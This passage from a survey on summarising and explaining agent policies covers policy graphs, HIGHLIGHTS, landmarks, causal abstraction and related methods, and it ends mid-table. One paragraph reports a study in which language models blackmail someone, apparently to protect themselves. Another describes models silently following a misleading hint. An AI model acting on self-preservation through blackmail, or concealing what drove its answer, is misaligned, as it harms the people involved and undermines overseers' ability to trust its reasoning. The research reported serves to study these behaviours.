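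The arrow is labelled 0.40, but no state in the group has a 0.40 chance of leading to B. In the most common state the agent nearly always goes somewhere else, and in the rarest it always goes to B. The number also depends on how often the agent visits each state. If the visits were 20, 30 and 50 instead, the label would be 0.67, even with the same policy and the same three chances.

If merged states lead to different places, no transition probabilities for the group can be faithful to the original process, according to *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Averaging the states' probabilities is one choice, but no other number would solve the problem.

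The errors can add up over several steps. Suppose that whenever the agent doesn't move to B, it stays in the same state and tries again. Using the arrow's probability of 0.4, the chance of reaching B within two tries is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The true figure is 0.52, because most of the failures happen in the state where the chance is only 0.1. Topin and Veloso found a milder effect in tasks with random outcomes, where their graphs' predictions of the agent's actions became gradually less accurate for steps further ahead.

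Whether to split the group depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know how often the agent goes from this group to B, 0.40 is the right answer and no split is needed. If the user wants to predict the next move, 0.40 is off by 0.30 on average. Giving the 0.1 state its own node reduces the average error to 0.12, which is slightly better than the 0.15 from separating the 1.0 state. But if B stands for a collision, the state that always leads there should have its own node, even though it is the rarest.

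Splitting a node only helps if the user can tell the new groups apart. If the states differ in a way the user can't observe, it is better to keep one node and write "0.40 on average, from 0.1 to 1.0" on the arrow.

A missing arrow can also mislead. The graph comes from recorded moves, so a missing arrow means only that the agent wasn't recorded making that move. The move may still be possible, as *StructRL* (2026) points out.

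### Labels and the number of groups

A graph is hard to use if its nodes have no names. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) is a method designed for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. The user first writes simple statements about the task, such as "the car is moving fast", and the program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.

To form groups, CAPS mixes the recorded data with artificial points spread evenly over the range of possible values. It then trains a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. Regions where real points are dense become groups. The data for each state include the agent's action and the state's value, so states that look alike but that the agent treats differently tend to end up in different groups.

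The tree also lets the user set the number of groups. Cutting it near the top gives a few large groups, and cutting it lower down divides them into smaller ones. For users who don't want to choose, CAPS picks the height with the lowest total of

value error + average uncertainty about the action + α × number of groups

The value error compares a group's average value with the value predicted from the groups its arrows lead to. The printed formula leaves out the reward earned along the way, so even a perfect grouping can have an error if the task gives a reward at every step. The uncertainty is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a group, and highest if it takes every action equally often. The weight α sets the penalty for each extra node.

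CAPS then labels each group with the user's statements that are true in more than a certain share of its states. It joins two statements with "and" if they tend to be true together, and otherwise with "or". An earlier method by Hayes and Shah accepted a statement only if it was true in every state, so a single exception could rule it out. For one group in a pole-balancing task, that method therefore produced no label. CAPS labelled the same group, but part of its label was that the cart is "either moving left or right", which gives the user very little information.

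If a method allows exceptions, its label can be wrong for some states. Suppose a group contains 100 rover states: 60 with a low battery at the lander, 32 with a low battery on the way there, and 8 with a full battery at the lander. A method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) keeps the most common combinations until they cover a chosen share of the group, and labels the group only with what those combinations have in common. With a share of 90%, it would keep the first two combinations and label the group "battery low", which is false for eight states. CAPS, with a threshold of one half, would produce the label "battery low or at the lander", which is true of all 100 states but less specific.

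Another option is to define the groups by the statements themselves, so that every label fits exactly. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, compare this with automatic grouping, which may place a boundary, such as the one between "high" and "low" sugar, at an arbitrary point that means nothing to a person. Their workflow lets the user propose statements, measures how simple and reliable the resulting graph is, and asks the user to revise the statements if necessary. CAPS avoids some of this work because its statements don't affect the groups, so badly chosen statements spoil only the labels.

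McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS with online workers on a task called Mountain Car, in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Each worker saw a picture of the car and, except in one condition, a graph. Workers had to say which node matched the picture and, after learning the correct node, predict what the agent would do next.

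| Explanation | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An older graph with pictures | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 workers per graph who took the longest. The 3% is far below the one-third that random guessing would score, since the car has only three possible actions. People's intuitions about this task were evidently misleading, which is why the researchers chose it.

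CAPS clearly helped, but neither of the other graphs had text labels. Matching a picture to a node without a label is close to impossible, so the labels may account for most of the difference. The study doesn't show that CAPS forms better groups. (Measuring how far a graph misdescribes the policy is a separate test.)

### Grouping by where the agent is going

Topin and Veloso sort states by action, and CAPS uses the action as one of its inputs. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that grouping by action can be too detailed to follow. In their example, an agent walks through four rooms connected by doors to reach a corner. Grouping by action puts every square where the agent moves up into one group. These squares are scattered over several rooms, and it is hard to say what they have in common other than the action.

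Their method groups squares that the agent is likely to move between under its policy. A move with probability *p* counts as a distance of −log *p*, so the shortest route between two squares is the one the agent is most likely to follow. For example, a route of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a total probability of 0.72, so it is shorter than a single move with probability 0.5. The method puts squares in the same group if the distances between them are short. It also favours keeping a square in a group if many of the routes out of the group pass through that square. Without any information about walls, the method recovered the four rooms almost exactly.

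However, a user can't predict the agent's next action from such a group, since the agent may move in several directions within one room. Groups based on actions are better for someone who has to stay out of a robot's way and so needs to know its next move. Someone who wants to know what the robot is trying to do would probably prefer groups based on rooms.

Luss and colleagues tested their method on that second kind of question, using a small version of *Pac-Man*. They trained one agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, then asked participants to work out which agent an explanation described. After the researchers removed five probable duplicates, 32 responses remained. Participants were right significantly more often with the route-based groups than with rules based on actions (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the route-based explanations as unclear, compared with more than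 25% of the action-based ones. But the explanations also differed in format, as the route-based version showed actual game boards with a target highlighted, while the other showed rules and maps of possible positions.

Large games have too many states to group all at once, so the method considered only states within eight moves of the current one. The researchers chose a number of groups that people could understand.

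A door belongs to two rooms, so it is awkward for any method that puts each state in exactly one group. In *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) let such states belong to several groups to different degrees. They report a good balance between the number of groups and the reward an agent can earn with them, except in tasks where the connections between states carry little information.

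### Merging what makes little difference

In an older approach, Horvitz and Klein (1993) group states according to how much would be lost by ignoring the differences between them. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, they compare how useful each action would be in each state. States can share a group if the largest difference in any action's usefulness between them is below a chosen tolerance. Raman and colleagues' measure for selecting variables, the largest gap in the value of any action, follows the same idea.

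Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a university department. The engineers score each action for efficiency and for quietness, and at first they give efficiency 90% of the weight. After complaints about disrupted classes, they give quietness 90% instead. The gap between an office and a restroom then changes as follows:

| Action | Gap when efficiency counts most | Gap when quietness counts most |
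|---|---|---|
| Recharge and look around | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ask people for help | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Wander and look around | 0 | 0 |
| Gather rubbish | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Largest gap | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The engineers group offices with classrooms and hallways under the original weights, but with classrooms and restrooms under the new ones. The building hasn't changed, so a graph of the robot's behaviour would need new nodes only because the robot's priorities are different.

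The largest gap can greatly overstate how much a merger worsens the robot's performance. With the original weights, the best action is to ask for help in an office and to wander in a restroom. A robot that treated a restroom as an office would ask for help there, which scores 0.65 instead of 0.70. The loss is only 0.05 because the largest gap, 0.45, is for recharging, which isn't the best action in either place. The gap is the safer criterion if someone may later ask about recharging. The loss is a better guide for a user who only wants to know whether the distinction affects how well the robot does its job.

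### Teams of agents

Each added agent multiplies the number of combined states. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a graph for three robots that had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Even after grouping, it had 63 nodes and 577 arrows. They kept only the most probable path from start to finish, which had eight states, and then reduced it to the moments when robots completed a task. This left a chart with three entries: a drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire. In a study with 116 people, participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with such charts and 0.9 with an animation of the most probable path.

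That method treats the team as having a single policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) deals with robots that each follow their own policy, see only their surroundings and share no clock. Each node in its summary is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow means one task came before another.

The program builds the diagram from each robot's list of completed tasks. Suppose robot 1 did A and then C, robot 2 did B and then C, and robot 3 did A and then B. The program creates one node for each task and draws arrows from A to C, from B to C and from A to B. It then deletes the arrow from A to C, because the other two imply it. This leaves the chain A → B → C, which no single robot's record contains. Without robot 3's record, the diagram would not specify the order of A and B.

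In a search-and-rescue scenario with nine robots and seven tasks, the new diagrams had 8 nodes, one for each task and one for the start. A comparison method adapted from CAPS needed 534 nodes. Both methods recorded only tasks, but the adapted method drew a separate graph for each robot and included every sequence that occurred in 100 episodes. The new diagram shows each task once, however many robots worked on it, and specifies an order only where the records establish one.

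It also covers only one episode, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, and drawing them all would take 800 nodes.

In the user study, 20 people tried both methods. The new method showed them the three most common plans as tables with rules about the order of tasks, along with how often each plan occurred. With it, they answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the separate graphs, and took about as long. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the new method.

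The separate graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence, which can be misleading. Suppose robot 1 fights the fire in 60% of episodes and robot 2 in the other 40%, and whichever robot isn't fighting the fire rescues the victim or removes the obstacle, equally often. Fighting the fire is each robot's most likely task, but they never do it together. Showing whole plans avoids this mistake, but in the nine-robot task every episode was different, so the three most common plans would cover only 3 episodes out of 100.

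To cover more of them, the method in the 2026 paper also combines the diagrams to answer questions. Its answers separate what must happen from what may happen, as in "Task B *may* need to be completed". In a second study, 21 people got significantly more questions right with these answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions and combined separate explanations for each robot.

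## Choosing the key actions and subgoals

A graph of grouped states covers a whole policy, but someone deciding whether to trust a delivery robot may not want to study one. They might learn more from five short clips of the robot at work, or from a list of its subgoals, such as the places it always passes through. The clips keep a few moments and drop the rest, while each subgoal stands for all the actions that lead to it.

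### Moments when the choice matters

The simplest way to learn how an agent behaves is to watch it, but most of what it does will be dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a program that picks out the moments worth watching. The program treats a state as important if the choice of action there greatly affects the outcome. In a city, taking one turn rather than the next may hardly change a car's arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

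The importance of a state *s* is the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

*I*(*s*) = max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The program runs the agent in simulation and calculates this gap for every state. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in Amir and Amir's experiments. Once it has five, it adds a new state only if that state is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it replaces. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states (the important one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it), because a single frame wouldn't show what the agent was doing. After choosing a state, the program waits for 50 states before it considers another, so the clips don't overlap.

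The most important moments are often alike. In *Pac-Man*, all five clips could be narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose a two-clip summary contains an escape (importance 60) and a clip of the agent eating a power pellet (importance 20), and the agent then makes another escape (importance 50). The original program would replace the pellet clip, because 50 is more than 20, and show two escapes. The variant compares the new escape with the old one and keeps the summary as it is, because 50 is less than 60.

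### Worst action or second-best action

The gap between an agent's values for its best and worst actions can depend on an action the agent would never consider. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, found that this measure stopped working well when they moved from a game with four actions to one with nine. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, and an agent's values for actions it avoids can be arbitrarily low because it has little experience of them. The researchers therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead.

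The two measures can pick different moments:

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.8, −50 | 60 | 0.2 |
| B | 10, 4, 3 | 7 | 6 |

In state A, one action would be disastrous, but two others are good, and it hardly matters which of those two the agent takes. In state B, no action would be disastrous, but only one is good. If there is room for only one clip, it would show state A under the original measure and state B under the revised one.

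A safety inspector might therefore use best minus worst to find the decisions where a mistake would be most serious. Best minus second best shows where the agent's exact choice of action mattered, which suits someone who wants to understand the agent's strategy or why it didn't take the next most attractive option.

The revised measure is also flawed, because it can miss important decisions when two actions have the same effect. In the nine-action game, "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. If both lead to safety and every other action leads into a ghost, the two highest values are equal, so the importance is zero. One could prevent this by treating equivalent actions as one before calculating the gap.

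### What people learn from the clips

Amir and Amir trained three *Pac-Man* agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In an online experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They chose the better one significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and people mistook this for poor play.

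A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Its more varied clips helped participants significantly in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but not in the other two. One clip showed the weakest agent being caught by a ghost, and participants often gave this as the reason for their choice.

Huber and colleagues tested whether it also helps to highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced each decision. They trained one agent on the ordinary score, one on rewards for power pellets alone, and one with an extra penalty for being caught. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without the highlighting. Participants picked the better of two agents in three comparisons. They also selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them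 for wrong ones.

| Moments shown | Highlighting | Better agent chosen | Score for key objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random moments without highlighting barely beat chance at picking the better agent, where guessing would be right half the time. Without highlighting, showing important moments instead significantly improved both the choice of agent (p = 0.014) and the object score (p = 0.008). Highlighting didn't significantly improve either measure. Its largest gain, from 54% to 65% in picking the better agent, could be due to chance (p = 0.062), and the same group did worse at identifying the key objects.

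Many participants apparently ignored the highlighting, since fewer than a third of their justifications mentioned it. Others may have misread it. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent that hadn't yet learned what mattered, because its attention was spread across the screen and it seemed to consider more information. Participants with a background in AI seemed to benefit more when they compared agents, but there were only 17 of them.

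### Facts that every run must meet

Clips show separate moments, so the viewer has to work out how they lead to the goal. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) instead summarises a policy by its *landmarks*, which are facts that become true at some point in every successful run. In its example, an assistant plans a trip from home to a flight. The policy has branches for delays and other contingencies, which make it too large to read, but every branch passes through the same few points. The assistant can therefore tell the user to get to the first station, then the airport shuttle station, the airport and gate 10, and finally to board the plane. The user can then ask, for example, "What if I avoid the shuttle station?"

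Being at the airport is a landmark of the task of catching a flight, because nobody can catch a flight without being there. Taking a taxi isn't necessary, but if a policy always uses one, being in a taxi is a landmark of that policy. TLdR looks for policy landmarks, which include all the task landmarks and often some more.

To find landmarks, the method converts the policy into a planning problem without chance, which existing planning software can analyse. It creates one action for each state the policy can reach. The action's conditions are all the variables that are true in that state. Its effects are all the variables that at least one outcome of the policy's choice could make true, and no action makes a variable false. A fact is a landmark if every plan for the converted problem requires it.

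For example, suppose the train from the first station stops at either the north or the south gate of the shuttle station, and shuttles run to the airport from both gates. This part of the converted problem has three actions:

| State in the policy | The action requires | The action makes true |
|---|---|---|
| First station | At first station | At shuttle station, at north gate, at south gate |
| North gate | At shuttle station, at north gate | At airport |
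| South gate | At shuttle station, at south gate | At airport |

We can test whether a fact is a landmark by blocking every action that requires it and checking whether the traveller can still reach the airport. Neither gate is a landmark, because the traveller can use the other gate if one is blocked. If we block "at shuttle station", the traveller can't take either shuttle, so that fact is a landmark. "At the north gate or at the south gate" would be a landmark too, but TLdR uses only single facts to keep the summary simple.

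Every fact that this method finds is a landmark of the policy, but the method can miss some landmarks. Suppose a traveller always either reaches the right terminal without her ticket or has her ticket but ends up at the wrong terminal. The policy sends her to the help desk in both cases, so the help desk is a landmark. But the converted action makes "at the right terminal" and "has ticket" true together, so a plan can skip the help desk, and the method overlooks it. A larger version that has a separate action for each outcome and includes the variables that become false finds every landmark.

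Sreedharan and colleagues counted the landmarks in four types of standard test problem. These are the averages, without the facts that belong to the start or the goal:

| Type of problem | States the policy can reach | Policy landmarks | Task landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 104.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Lifts | 13.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Driving with possible flat tyres | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
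| A harder version with flat tyres | 3,973 | 6.25 | 0 |

The reduction is greatest for the policy with thousands of states. For lifts, seven facts replace only about 13 states. If chance plays no part, the policy goes through a single sequence of states, so every state is a landmark and the summary is as long as the plan. For nearly deterministic tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend showing the task landmarks first. A user who wants to know what happens between two landmarks can run the method again, with one landmark as the start and the next as the goal.

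They also tested whether people choose landmarks when they summarise a policy. Participants read about a policy for a trip or a delivery and picked four of 13 facts for a summary. The 41 participants who passed a comprehension check made 164 choices, and 125 of these (76.2%) were landmarks. Picking at random would have given 46% for the trip, where six of the 13 facts were landmarks, and 38% for the delivery, where five were. Landmarks therefore seem to be natural subgoals, although the study didn't test whether reading a list of them helps people understand the policy better.

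### What an agent can do

Landmarks describe how one policy reaches one goal, but before giving an agent a new task, a user may want to know what it is capable of. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022) illustrate this in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* with a game in which the hero, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes. A list of keystrokes is too detailed to be useful, and it would be the same for an expert agent and for one that never wins. "Defeat Ganon" is a *capability*, something this particular agent can bring about by combining keystrokes.

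The method needs the agent, a simulator and a list of facts in the user's own terms, such as "Link is next to Ganon" or "Link has the key". It works as follows:

1. Give the agent random tasks and record the states it passes through.
2. Translate each state into the user's terms, and merge consecutive states that are identical in those terms.
3. Treat each remaining change as a possible capability. If "Ganon is alive" becomes false, that is one of its effects.
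4. Replace specific objects and places with placeholders, so that the same change in different parts of the game counts as one capability.
5. Work out the conditions by experiment. Each fact may have to be true, may have to be false or may not matter. The method finds a test for which two of these possibilities predict different results, asks the agent to get from one state to another, and rejects the possibility that turns out to be wrong.

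According to the resulting description, if Link is next to Ganon and Ganon is alive, Link can reach a state where Ganon is defeated and his cell is empty.

This leaves out the step of turning to face Ganon, which Link must do to defeat him, because the user's terms don't include the direction Link is facing. The description is still correct because Link can turn first. In general, whenever two detailed states look the same in the user's terms, the method requires that the agent can get from one to the other. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything and that nothing happens by chance. It therefore wouldn't suit the robot cook whose mixing fails one time in four, because its descriptions can't include probabilities.

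In the user study, 41 people read descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 read descriptions of six capabilities. For each of five questions, they saw two pictures of the game and had to say what sequence of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from one to the other. The group with capabilities was significantly faster on all five questions (p < 0.05) and got more answers right. Some of this advantage probably came from the type of question, because a few capabilities are easier to trace than a long string of keystrokes. The study also tested only whether people understood what the agent could do. A person who knows that Link can defeat Ganon still doesn't know whether the agent will fight him first or go for the key.

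If developers plan for explanation from the start, they can train the agent on named subtasks instead of discovering its capabilities afterwards. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on making the policy interpretable. Some of these give each subtask a symbolic label or a description in ordinary language.

### Influential sentences in a model's reasoning

Language models don't normally provide a value for each possible next step. But many write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, and this chain of thought can be hundreds of sentences long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look for the sentences that most influence the final answer. They use *resampling*, which means making the model write the rest of its reasoning again from a chosen point. Because the model picks its words partly at random, each continuation can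 end in a different answer.

To measure the influence of a sentence *S*, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep the text up to and including *S*, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before *S*, and let the model write a new sentence and finish from there, also 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations from step 2 in which the new sentence is too similar in meaning to *S*.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs with and without *S*.

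If *p*(*x*) is the share of continuations that give answer *x* with *S*, and *p*′(*x*) is the share without it, the importance of *S* is

sum over *x* of *p*′(*x*) × ln(*p*′(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. For example, suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time after *S* but only 30% of the time after a sentence with a different meaning, and only one wrong answer is possible. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

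The third step has a large effect on the result. Suppose that 60 of the 100 new sentences repeat *S* in different words and also lead to the right answer 80% of the time. If we keep them, the overall rate of right answers without *S* is 60% instead of 30%, and the importance falls to about 0.10. A sentence would then seem unimportant merely because the model was likely to write it anyway.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially heads for an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of getting the right answer rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, misses this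 turning point because the model has chosen the right approach but hasn't yet done the calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 chains of thought from ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than calculations, even though calculations were the most common type. This is probably because a calculation often follows from the plan. If we delete the calculation, the model does it again. A good summary of the reasoning would therefore focus on the plan and the changes of direction.

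Resampling and HIGHLIGHTS both measure how much the outcome depends on a single step. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates, whereas resampling shows what the model actually does next. Resampling is more reliable but takes much more computation. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one takes about 14,400 continuations.

The model may also leave out an idea at one point and return to it later, which makes the original sentence look less important than it was. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the continuations in which the idea never returns. It also measures how many times a sentence must be resampled before the idea stops returning.

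They applied this to a test scenario in which language models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Some of the models' reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed someone. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. A summary of the most striking sentences would therefore have given the wrong reason for the model's behaviour.

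### Long runs by language model agents

Language models also work as agents that search the web, run commands and edit files, often for hundreds of steps. Resampling is harder for these agents because restarting from, say, step 40 means restoring every file and web page to its earlier state, and a sent email can't be taken back. Several works from 2026 instead use a language model to pick out the steps that mattered from the record of a run.

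*GenMem* (2026) prompts a model for a numbered list of steps, the steps that most affected the final answer, and the evidence found along the way. The model must not invent tools or evidence, and if a run consists only of a final answer, the summary must mark it as weakly supported instead of making up a procedure. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) summarises the work of coding agents under four headings: the goal, the context explored, the edits and an overview of the path. The model may describe only what the record shows, without guessing whether the work is correct or what the agent was thinking. These are good rules for any summary, although these two papers use the summaries as memory for agents and as data for predicting benchmark scores.

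*CRISP* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses a stricter definition, in which a step is critical only if it is needed for the shortest chain of evidence for the final answer. This excludes searches that a later step made redundant and steps that only ruled out a wrong option. The result is similar to a minimal sufficient set of variables and has a similar limitation, because a user who asks "Why this answer and not that one?" may need to see the step that ruled out the alternative.

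Other researchers look for the step at which a run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports tests on 869 runs, in which a method scores only if it names the exact step that annotators marked as the critical error. One method sensibly narrows the search by first flagging steps that break an explicit rule, then asks a language model to choose among the errors. The scoring is based on the assumption that each failure has one critical step, but some failures build up gradually.

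*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) is the paper most directly concerned with users. It tests how well eight language models identify the consequential decisions in an agent's work, and how their reviews can direct a user's checks. One part of the test scores whether a model notices a missing constraint and asks a useful question about it. This matters because an agent may fill a gap in its instructions with a guess. That guess can be the most consequential decision of the run, yet it may not stand out in the list of commands.

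A language model's choice of the key steps in a run is only a judgement until somebody tests it. The blackmail example shows that a sentence can seem to explain a decision but have almost no influence on it. If the agent worked in a restorable copy of the real environment, it would be worth rerunning the agent from just before the few steps marked as decisive in the summary.

### What a summary of key moments leaves out

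Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 200. Amir and Amir's program recorded 50 runs, which would miss the behaviour about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰). It would take about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, and it would still have to rank among the five most important moments. Landmarks exclude such behaviour because they include only what happens in every run.

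If a rare event appears in a summary, viewers may think it is typical. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) recommends giving people information such as how likely the agent is to encounter each state. A caption such as "seen in 1 of 50 runs" would be enough.

The key actions can leave out harm that accumulates slowly, even if it happens in every run. Imagine a billing agent that is rewarded for revenue and rounds each bill up by 10 cents. If values are in dollars, the gap in value between rounding up and charging the right amount is 0.1. After 500 bills the customers have lost 50 dollars, but a single state like B, with a gap of 6 or 7, would outrank every one of those decisions.

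Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If the rate rises from 10% to 60% over 50 sentences, each sentence adds only one percentage point on average, so no sentence stands out as the key one. The hint also made the model use the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered its reasoning less, and a list of key sentences can't show doubts that the model left out.

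Importance measures based on an agent's values also miss anything that doesn't affect the agent's rewards. If a cleaning robot gets no penalty for breaking a vase, driving through the vase and driving around it have nearly the same value, so the moment seems unimportant. The measures may also miss dangerous situations that a poorly trained agent doesn't recognise. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This could help if one agent is badly trained, but not if all of them learned from the same faulty rewards. To identify the vase moment as important, one would have to calculate importance from the user's priorities instead of the agent's.

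People may not notice that a summary leaves anything out. When Amir and Amir's participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it omits. It therefore makes sense to add a few randomly chosen moments, labelled as such, and totals over all recorded runs for whatever the user cares about, such as collisions, deleted files or money. For the billing agent, the most useful line in the summary would be the total overcharge of 50 dollars.

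## Finding key variables inside a neural network

The methods described so far all start from something a person can read, such as a list of variables, a set of named rewards or a written chain of thought. A neural network has nothing like this inside. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its *activation*, from the activations in earlier layers. If a language model answers a question with a single word, there is no written reasoning to choose from, only activations. We therefore have to find variables in the network before we can pick out the important ones.

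Individual neurons rarely work as variables. A neuron typically serves several unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Researchers can instead guess a simple description of the computation and test whether the network fits it, or break the network into more readable parts and trace how they interact.

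### Swapping internal states

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and we guess that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*. The guess is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, *S* = *a* + *b*, and an output, *S* + *c*. The model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing *S* and making the matching change inside the network always lead to the same output. Atticus Geiger and others developed this idea for neural networks, starting with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which uses an addition network as its example.

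They test a guess with an *interchange intervention*, which swaps part of the network's internal state between two inputs. Take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, 6, 8:

1. Run the network on 4, 6, 8 and record the activations at the place where we think it stores *a* + *b*.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
3. Let the network finish and read its answer.

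In the small model, the swap replaces *S* = 3 with *S* = 10, so the answer should be 10 + 3 = 13. Any other answer counts against the guess, and it may indicate what the place stores instead:

| What the place stores | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Only *a* | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The final total | 18 |

An answer of 13 doesn't prove that the network has already added *a* and *b* at that point. The network would also answer 13 if the place stored separate copies of the two numbers, because the swap would replace both. We could tell the difference by swapping only part of the place. If that part held the copy of *a*, the answer would be 9.

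The network and the small model can agree on one swap by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps where their outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses as its measure of faithfulness. At 90% accuracy, the small model is wrong about one swap in ten, and those failures may all involve one kind of input.

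### The general theory

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more general definition. Let *L* be the network and *H* the small model. A translation between them has two parts: τ turns states of the network into states of the small model, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. The translation is exact if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

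τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

If we interfere with the network, run it and simplify the result, we must get the same thing as if we interfere with the small model in the corresponding way and run that. Saribatur and colleagues' condition for the flower rules has the same form, but it only has to hold for different inputs, whereas this condition must also hold when someone changes the calculation partway through.

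The equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A *constructive abstraction* does, by giving each variable of the small model its own set of neurons, with no overlap. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), any such abstraction can be broken down into three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables and merging values. These are the same kinds of removal and grouping used on a rover's task model, but applied to neurons.

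Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built network that determines whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The network has 13 variables: four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Its first two neurons compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ for the first pair, with negative results set to zero. If the pair matches, both neurons are zero, and otherwise one of them is positive. The small model merges these neurons into a yes-or-no variable, "the first pair matches", which is true when both are zero. It does the same for the second pair and leaves out the second layer of neurons, so it has seven variables.

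### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Suppose the addition network has two neurons that hold *S* + 2*c* and *S* − 2*c*, and it computes its answer as three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, the neurons are 9 and −3. For 4, 6, 8, they are 26 and −6. Neither neuron holds *S*, but their average does, so only a swap of the average gives the predicted answer:

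| Swapped | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
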